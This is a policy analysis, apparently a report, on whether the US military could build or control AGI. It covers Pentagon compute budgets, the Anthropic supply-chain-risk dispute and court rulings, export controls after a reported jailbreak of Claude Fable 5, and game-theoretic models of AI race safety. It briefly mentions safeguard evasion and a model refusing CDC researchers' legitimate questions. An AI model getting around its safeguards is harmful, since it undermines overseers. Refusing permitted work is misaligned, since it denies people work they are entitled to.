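The Army can also provide land. In March 2026 it chose companies to build commercial data centres at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, according to DefenseScoop's *data centers* page. A data centre on an Army base can look like a military AI project even when the Army is only the landlord. Some members of Congress are wary of such proposals, and *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reports that the House defence bill would require scrutiny of them.

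The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is closer to frontier research because it includes building large scientific models. By autumn 2026 the department had selected 278 projects at 342 institutions, and its partners had promised more than $800 million in computing power, AI models, research support and money. These figures come from an investment newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Who's Going to Pay for the AI Boom?*, and are hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion of computing power that Townhall reported. Either way, the companies are supplying computing power and models to the government. The work is also spread over 278 projects in chemistry, physics, energy and other fields rather than concentrated in one large effort to train a general system, although it might produce methods that matter for AGI.

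### Training a leading model without the companies

The state's best argument is that training one model costs much less than running an AI company. Banyan Hill describes a campus on Energy Department land in Ohio where OpenAI has agreed to lease 8 gigawatts of computing capacity. It cites earlier estimates that a site this size could cost at least $500 billion, which works out to about $62 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $29.5 billion would buy just under half a gigawatt, although secure buildings would probably cost more.

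In 2025, xAI trained Grok 4 with a cluster of about 200,000 chips, which would draw very roughly 300 megawatts with cooling. If the Pentagon had the half-gigawatt AI Arsenal today, put it all in one place and used it only for training, it could probably train a model on the scale of the leading ones of 2025.

The AI Arsenal would be spread over several sites, and its chips would be used much of the time to run models for soldiers and officials. Its buildings don't exist yet. If Congress funded them in early 2027, they might open in 2028, by which time AI companies expect to have campuses of several gigawatts. The budget request would need to be several times larger, and repeated every year, to keep pace with those companies.

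The final training run is only part of the cost of developing an advanced model. Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, most of it on experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of the models it released. A government that budgeted only for the final run would have to guess what the companies had learned from their experiments.

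The U.S. government already owns some of the world's best supercomputers. El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, cost about $600 million and has about 44,000 processors that can train AI models. But it is several times smaller than xAI's 2025 cluster, and it is used full-time to simulate nuclear weapons. The government's advantage in chips is mainly legal. It can move its own orders to the front of a supplier's queue, as the U.S.-China Commission recommended for AI. This would be very useful to a state with money to spend, but the state would still depend on the same suppliers as everyone else.

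Electric power may be the resource a state is best placed to secure. The US government owns large areas of land with power connections, including old nuclear sites, and can speed up permits for itself. But it has been leasing that land to developers. OpenAI plans to build a campus in Ohio on a site that used to enrich uranium for the government.

### People and clearances

Researchers are probably harder to get than chips. Aschenbrenner thinks a national project would need a few hundred of them, a small number for the Pentagon. But most people with recent experience training leading models work for a handful of companies. Those companies have also become much more secretive about their methods, so a newcomer can't learn everything it needs from published papers.

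Pay is one obstacle to hiring AI researchers. In 2025 the salary cap for most US federal civil servants was $195,200. That summer OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his researchers signing bonuses of $100 million. The government can get around its cap by giving the work to a contractor, as it does at most of the national laboratories, but Congress would probably object if a contractor paid one researcher $100 million.

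Some researchers might join a government project out of patriotism or because they thought it would be safer than a company's, and others might want to work on secret problems that no company has. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, including people from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir. This arrangement is a cheap way to get advice but a poor way to build a laboratory, because the officers keep their other jobs.

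Security clearances would shrink the pool further. Access to top-secret work normally requires American citizenship, and the background checks can take most of a year. MacroPolo, a research group, found in 2022 that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degrees in China and 37% in the United States. Many of those who studied in China may since have become citizens, so the figure may overstate how many people a clearance requirement would exclude. Even so, a project open only to people who could get a clearance quickly would probably lose a large part of the field, and some of the researchers it excluded might work for a rival.

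In a war or a panic, Congress could remove many of these obstacles by paying any salary and relaxing the rules on citizenship. But it would still need a few years to turn money into buildings, working chips and an experienced team, and the companies would keep improving in the meantime. A state that began from nothing in 2027 would therefore be unlikely to reach AGI first unless progress at the companies stalled or a new method made their lead in computing power matter much less.

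Copying an existing model would be quicker. Emil Michael told the Senate hearing in May that China was distilling American models, which means training new models on their answers, for a fraction of the original price. The Pentagon could do something similar, or start from a model whose weights are free to download. Either approach would give it a capable system of its own at modest cost, but that system couldn't be the first, because someone else would have to build the original.

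### What could escape the accounting

Public budgets leave out secret work, so they can't rule out a hidden project. Breaking Defense found $2.4 billion in the 2027 request to "accelerate disruptive capabilities" in AI, with the details classified. Reconciliation makes other money hard to trace. The Congressional Research Service notes that the previous reconciliation law provided some defence funds for broad purposes, without the usual explanation of which budget lines they belonged to.

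Still, secret budgets have limits. The United States publishes its total intelligence budget request, which was $115.5 billion for fiscal 2026 across civilian and military agencies. That pays for satellites, spies, analysts and much else. A hidden AGI project that took a tenth of it would have less than $12 billion a year, and the agencies would surely notice the loss. To match the largest companies' spending in secret, a project would have to take most of the intelligence budget or hide an enormous sum elsewhere. It would also need hundreds of thousands of chips from a company that reports its sales every quarter, and the sudden disappearance of a few hundred well-known researchers would be hard to explain.

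A small project is much easier to hide. If a team at an intelligence agency found a far more efficient way to train models, it might need only a modest cluster, and it would have no reason to publish. There is a precedent, since British codebreakers invented public-key cryptography in secret several years before academics did. There is no public sign of a similar breakthrough in AI, but there wouldn't be one if the secret had held. A small secret project is unlikely to reach AGI first if AGI mainly needs more computing power. It has a better chance if AGI depends on a new idea, although companies employ far more of the people who might have that idea.

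A defence agency would find it easiest to keep secret the terms of a contract with a company, which might include early access to an unreleased model. The company would supply the chips, the power and most of the staff, and a few hundred million dollars could give the agency influence over a system that had cost many billions to build.

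## How a government can steer or take over a private laboratory

A defence agency that can't afford to build AGI might still control a company that can. Since 2025 the US government has tried several ways to do this, most of them on Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Some of its powers affect only who may use a finished model, but others could change what a company builds, and those matter more for whether the first AGI will come out of military work.

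### What a buyer can ask for

A purchase contract is the weakest of these powers. An agency can choose its suppliers and ask for almost any terms, but a company can refuse. AI developers also set their own terms, usually in a usage policy that lists what customers agree not to do with a model.

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial version's and allowed officials to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited the mass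 surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

So the Pentagon's business led to a somewhat different product. The commercial version has safeguards that can intervene when they detect a harmful request, while Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. But $200 million is about 0.01% of the almost $2 trillion at which Anthropic went public in November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A customer that small can get a special version of a model but will struggle to decide what the company trains next.

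### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a clause letting it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

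Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave partly technical reasons for refusing. He told Emil Michael that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be terrible. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that lawmakers wrote existing law without AI's abilities in mind. If so, a promise to stay within the law protects people less than it seems to.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that work without human involvement, as WFMD reported. If neither side wanted these uses, the argument was mainly about who should decide. Hegseth said no supplier would hold a veto over his department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends this position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned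 with Trump, arguing that armed forces can't plan properly around a crucial AI system if its supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. This worry is reasonable, but it is mostly a reason to buy from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch away from Claude.

The restrictions were also weaker than they might seem from the quarrel. Anthropic was asking the Pentagon for a promise it had no technical means of enforcing, and it couldn't directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude.

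On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. A little over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

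### The designation and the two courts

A supply-chain risk designation is a government finding that a supplier endangers security, and it restricts the use of that supplier in defence work. Governments have normally reserved the label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. On 3 March Hegseth formally applied it to Anthropic under two laws. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

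Hegseth had also announced a much broader ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. This was potentially the most dangerous measure for the company, because Amazon and Google are defence contractors and both supply it with computing power. If fully enforced, the ban could have left Anthropic unable to train new models.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined on 8 April to suspend the designation challenged there. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in how the Pentagon gets AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

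Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The official justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three measures she was reviewing. Its main claim, which the government had since largely abandoned, was that Anthropic had a back door into its models after delivery. She also pointed out that the Pentagon kept negotiating after the ban and told Anthropic "we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

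On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Both rulings can stand because they rest on different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in Lin's case covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the law in the D.C. Circuit case covers manipulation by "any person". But the courts disagreed about motive. Lin saw retaliation for speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority saw a response to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term.

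The majority only had to find Hegseth's decision reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible Pentagon operation would break its terms. That agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. This is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a battle. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law also required malicious intent.

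Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority thought it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Both are true of every developer. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use the law against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A company that wants defence business would then have a reason to train its models to refuse less, and doing this for all its models might be cheaper than maintaining a separate military version.

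On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and it was still pending in late November. Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Until a court or the Pentagon changes the designation, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but Lin's injunction still blocks the measures she struck down.

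On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a risk, because its terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. His complaint covers more than the two restrictions Lin describes. Michael also said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". The military had used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, and in August the government was discussing working with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos.

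Anthropic therefore lost a customer because of the designation, and it told the court that it could also lose other contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But it hasn't changed its position on the two uses, and investors valued it at almost $2 trillion the day before Michael's interview. Exclusion from defence work is a weak threat to a company with many other customers, but it would be much more effective against a start-up that depended on the Pentagon.

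### Eight companies on classified networks

The government can grant or withhold access to classified networks, which companies want because it lets them into a market that few rivals can enter. Claude had been one of the few models available on those networks, largely through Palantir's Maven platform. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection AI. The companies agreed to provide their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

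That wording is close to the clause Anthropic had rejected. Yet TechSpot reports that several of the eight have said the military will not use their technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon answered that such uses would be illegal anyway and that companies should trust its oversight. A company can accept this if it trusts the government's reading of the law, but if officials later read the law differently, a public statement of what the company expected would protect it much less than a contract term.

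The agreements show that the Pentagon could replace a supplier within months, which weakens any single company's bargaining position. They mostly concern the use of models that the companies would have built anyway. Nvidia's Nemotron models, however, are open, so the Pentagon can inspect and modify them itself. This gives defence engineers more control than a usage policy could, although they would still be adapting a model trained by someone else.

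### Security rules and the Senate bill

A company that does classified work also needs a facility clearance, and the government can set rules for its buildings, networks and staff. Anthropic got a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, with its two restrictions already in force. These rules generally cover only the classified part of a business, so a company can keep training its commercial models with staff who have no clearance.

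A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would reach further into the companies. Vincent reported on it in October 2026. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to some other conditions. The defence secretary would have 180 days to write the rules, under which companies would have to:

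- tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights and training;
- disclose thefts, sabotage, evasions of safeguards and cases in which a model acted on its own without a prompt;
- report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovering them;
- report serious weaknesses or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding them to be serious;
- certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate.

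These duties would give the Pentagon a great deal of information about what a company had trained, but no power to choose what it trains. Because the bill relies on contracts, a developer could avoid the duties by staying out of defence work, and the Pentagon itself has pushed Anthropic out of that work. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

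### The White House accord

Four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, the company joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing an accord with Trump. The accord covers outside auditors, internal controls and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in September 2026. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Robles reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

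The Super Intelligence Force, the task force under Jay Clayton, is now implementing the accord. The promised auditors and minimum controls could make the companies safer, or at least easier to monitor, but the companies would still decide what to build. Because the signatories include the developers most likely to reach AGI first, the government could learn of a breakthrough through the Force.

The Pentagon has no public leading role in this work, but it could take part through its intelligence agencies. Nine of the 18 organisations in the intelligence community that Clayton oversees belong to the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency, which has unusual expertise in computer security. Such an agency could help test a model or investigate a theft. If it began to decide which models a company could train, the accord would no longer be voluntary.

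### When the Commerce Department stopped two models

Export controls have so far affected an AI developer more abruptly than anything the Pentagon has done. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad, and it can impose this requirement on a single company by letter. Giving a foreign citizen access to the technology inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a deemed export.

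At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received such an order for its two most advanced models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. Fable 5 was on sale to the public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, available only to selected partners. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who worked at Anthropic, and the company responded by shutting both off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that a US official confirmed the order, and calls it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

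The stated reason was security, but the government gave few details. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the warning came from Amazon. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It added that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop the release of new frontier models.

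On 26 June the department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that a technology will reach people who shouldn't have it. This fits Anthropic's account but doesn't establish how serious the jailbreak was. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

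In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The promise about future models gives the government some influence over systems that don't exist yet. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, and OpenAI said this shouldn't become the long-term default.

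An export order mainly controls who may use a model, but it can also make the next one harder to build, because many researchers at American laboratories are foreign citizens who could lose access to their company's best model. A government could use this to slow a laboratory down or force it to negotiate. It would be a poor way to obtain AGI, since it would drive away some of the people needed to build it. In this case, a civilian department issued the order to prevent misuse of a dangerous model, so the order is weak evidence of a military route to AGI.

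### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which could have forced Anthropic to work for the Pentagon. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War. It is the legal basis for the priority ratings that the U.S.-China Commission wanted for AI, and it lets the government finance production and demand information from industry. In October 2023, President Biden issued an order under the act that made developers of the largest AI models report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

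The government is not publicly known to have used the act to make an AI developer hand over or change a model. A priority order for computer chips would be an ordinary use of the act, but making a company supply its model without the usual restrictions would be much more doubtful. The rules under the act let a supplier turn down an order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier doesn't supply the product ordered. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was part of its regular terms and that a Claude trained to do everything the Pentagon wanted was a product it didn't make.

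Hegseth's two threats were also hard to reconcile. Lin observed that using the act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. If the courts did let the government use the act to demand a newly trained model, it would become one of the strongest tools short of ownership, because a defence agency could specify what a private laboratory builds.

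### Secrecy orders and nationalisation

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid an inventor to disclose an invention described in a patent application if disclosure would harm national security. Thousands of these secrecy orders are in force. In 1978 the National Security Agency had one placed on a computer scientist's encryption device, and the government withdrew the order after academics protested.

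The Invention Secrecy Act would be hard to use against a frontier developer, which can keep its training methods as trade secrets and never apply for a patent. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Congress has passed no such law for AI. A law like that would affect what gets built, because researchers who could discuss a method only within a cleared group would find it hard to improve on it elsewhere. No secrecy order against a leading AI developer is publicly known, but a company under one might not be allowed to disclose it.

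Nationalisation would go furthest, because the government would own the laboratory and could direct its research. No American president has done this to an AI developer, and one who tried it without Congress would face an unfavourable precedent. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Presidents have had clearer authority when Congress acted first. Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways in 1917 under a law passed the year before. The fictional seizure of OpenAI in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, in which the Supreme Court approves the use of emergency powers, would therefore need a more favourable court than Truman had, or support from Congress.

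The Constitution also requires the government to pay fairly for private property it takes. At its November valuation, Anthropic alone would cost more than the administration's entire defence request for 2027. A president could get some control for much less. In 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, and it obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. If a golden share in an AI developer covered training decisions, it would give the government some of the benefits of nationalisation.

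### What a real takeover would look like

The measures of 2025 and 2026 are a weak form of the military route, in which a private company adapts its products for a defence customer. The Pentagon obtained a special version of Claude, found new suppliers and punished a company that wouldn't accept its terms, but it didn't decide what any leading laboratory would train next. The D.C. Circuit's ruling could slowly change that if companies start to train their general models with the Pentagon's reaction in mind, though outsiders would find this hard to prove.

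A real takeover should be easier to see, because it would disrupt the companies' ordinary business. Any of these steps would be strong evidence of one:

- A defence or intelligence agency has to approve large training runs, or sets their goals.
- Researchers need security clearances to work on general models, as well as on versions for the government.
- The government moves the weights of unreleased models to sites that it guards and controls.
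- Congress pays for most of a laboratory's computing power, or the government takes a stake with a veto over research.
- An order under the Defense Production Act requires a developer to train a model to a military specification.

A veto over releases would be a less certain sign, because a civilian regulator might impose one for safety reasons, as the Commerce Department briefly did, and the company could still train whatever it liked. If the companies agreed to a takeover, as Aschenbrenner expects, there might be no lawsuit to reveal its terms. The first visible sign could be that a laboratory stopped selling its best models to the public without explaining why.

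## Models of how a race lowers safety

Race dynamics are the ways in which the fear of coming second changes how fast and how carefully companies or governments develop AGI. Several researchers have modelled these dynamics mathematically, so that they can change one thing, such as the number of rivals, and see whether the danger rises or falls. The models can show what has to be true for a race to make AGI more dangerous, but not how dangerous AGI is, because the researchers set that themselves.

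### Capability, safety and enmity

Most of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which stands for its talent, money and ideas, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner finishes its AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

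A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity, the amount a team loses when a rival wins safely instead of it. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams so hostile that they would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

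They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Teams might get there gradually, as each one cuts its precautions a little in response to the others. The result depends on what the teams know:

- With no information, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The paper describes this as close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was.
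- With private information, each team knows only its own capability.
- With public information, every team knows every other team's capability.

### How much safety a lead buys

Suppose that capabilities are public and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The paper gives the leader's safety level without the algebra, which is short:

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ.
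2. If it overtakes at just under that level, its expected payoff is about s − Δ.
3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
4. It therefore overtakes only if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that gives the runner-up no reason to overtake. That level is Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1, which matches the paper's formula.

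With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the runner-up could overtake with a safety of just under 0.4, for a payoff of nearly 0.4, compared with 0.36 for staying behind. When the leader chooses 0.5, both options are worth 0.3, so the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking.

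In this model, the leader cuts its precautions because the runner-up could overtake it, although the runner-up never does. A project that is ahead can therefore still be reckless. When the lead shrinks to zero, the leading project takes no precautions at any level of enmity above zero.

### More teams, more enmity and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so a large µ means skill matters more than risk-taking. The table applies their formulas with µ = 2.

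| Teams and enmity | Risk with no information | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Teams take more risks when there is more enmity between them, because losing hurts them more. Adding teams usually has the same effect, because the leader tends to have a smaller lead and a team that doesn't expect to win has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI.

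Less obviously, knowing where it stands can give a team a reason to take risks with safety. This happens when the team knows it is weak, or knows a rival is close behind, even if both are very capable. A team that doesn't know its position has no particular reason to take those risks.

Adding teams or information does not always raise the risk. With private information, an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team rarely beats four others. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 42% with public information and 56% with private. Complete ignorance is never riskier than either, but it can't be restored once a laboratory knows its own capability.

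The paper's advice is therefore mostly about reducing the number of teams and the enmity between them. It recommends that teams build trust, share discoveries and merge, and concludes that "friendly teams make friendly AIs". It also suggests steering research towards approaches in which teams gain little by cutting corners on safety.

### What changes when luck matters

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of that model, but the players are two states that want a dangerous military technology, and luck helps decide the winner. A number called decisiveness sets how much a higher score improves a state's chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 88% when it is 10, and almost always when it is 50.

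They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that public information about capabilities is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. States that learn each other's capabilities may slash their precautions if they turn out to be close, but may compete less if they turn out to be far apart. When luck matters a good deal, the benefit of finding a wide gap outweighs the harm of finding a narrow one.

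The earlier warning about information therefore applies best to races that a tiny lead can decide. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one, and low when researchers have to search through many ideas. The warning may still hold if AGI comes from larger versions of today's models, but governments probably have less to fear from openness if AGI needs a new idea.

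In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that a larger gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A state that is far behind and fears defeat may see an untested system as its only chance. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency in volunteers, although they had much less at stake than governments do.

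A firm can also know how capable its rival is without knowing whether the rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each advance their technology until they decide to stop, then keep the profits from what they have built. Only further development is dangerous. If another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 2% but carry a 3% chance of ending them, the firm wants to stop, provided its rival does too.

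If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by that point. If they find out slowly, both may carry on until there is a disaster. They also have to trust each other, because a firm that thinks its rival will never stop has little reason to stop itself. Inspectors who could confirm that a rival had stopped training could therefore make a race safer, even where publishing everyone's test scores would make it more dangerous.

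### A dilemma or a problem of trust

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), replaces the sliding scale of safety with a choice between two paces. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

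Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both accelerate. If it is less than c, they can also settle at the baseline pace.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so accelerating gains 16. With c at 10, a country gets 60 if both hold back and 66 if it accelerates alone, so it accelerates. With c at 30, it gets only 46 if it accelerates alone, so it will hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. The payoffs then have the same order as in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

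A country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, however large c is. It bears c either way, so holding back only lowers its chance of coming first. When c is 30, its payoff is 30 if it accelerates and 14 if it holds back. A shared fear of disaster therefore makes an agreement possible, but each side still needs a way to check that the other is keeping it.

In another version of the model, the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives and earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. In the earlier case, c is 10 and accelerating has a net advantage of 6. If AGI then has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the countries can hold back as long as the careful pace earns at least about 0.7 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, the careful pace has to earn at least 6 more. An agreement that held while AGI seemed distant could therefore break down as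 AGI came closer.

### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) begins with a race already under way. Two states can deploy an AGI worth V at a cost of I, and the first to deploy it gets almost all of that value. The system is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, it causes a catastrophe in which each state loses D.

Suppose the prize V is 50, the cost of deployment I is 10, the probability π of avoiding ruin is 0.8, the loss from ruin D is 200, and second place wins nothing. A state that deploys first expects 40 from the prize, minus 40 for the risk of ruin and 10 for deployment, for a total of −10. If it waits and its rival deploys, it gets no prize and still faces the risk of ruin, for a total of −40. It therefore deploys, even though it expects to end up worse off than if neither state had.

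Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the suicide region. In the example, it runs from 12.5 to 62.5. Above the lower limit, a state would rather deploy than let its rival do so, and above the upper limit, deployment is worthwhile in itself. Raising D, the harm from a disaster, from 200 to 1,000 moves the upper limit to 262.5. The lower limit stays at 12.5 because a state faces the same risk of disaster whoever deploys, so a worse disaster doesn't slow the race.

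This result holds only if a rival would immediately deploy an equally dangerous system if the state didn't deploy its own. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, it would be worth 0, which is better than −10. That is why Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, in which a state can stay safe by not striking first.

States may also believe that their own systems are safer. Suppose a state thinks its AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. Deploying first then lowers the chance of ruin by 10 percentage points, and since ruin is a loss of 200, this avoids an expected loss of 20. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy even a worthless AGI to stop its rival from going first. If both states think their own AGI is safer, fear of disaster makes both of them hurry.

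### A pause out of self-interest

Roussel and colleagues use similar assumptions to argue that enough fear of disaster could make states pause. They set the value of a safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − W and loss of control at −C. A state can race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, which carries none. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but luck also affects the outcome.

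For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, the formulas imply that each state will pause as long as the other does if a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the ratio is above about 8.9, a state will pause even if its rival races. If a safe loss is worth 0.3 times as much as a safe victory, instead of nothing, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty in the original case lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2.

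A state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. In the original case, with a moderate lead of 0.2, the leader will pause against a racing rival once C exceeds about 1.4. The state behind will race against a pausing leader until C reaches about 3.6. Between these values, the leader pauses while the other state races, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion.

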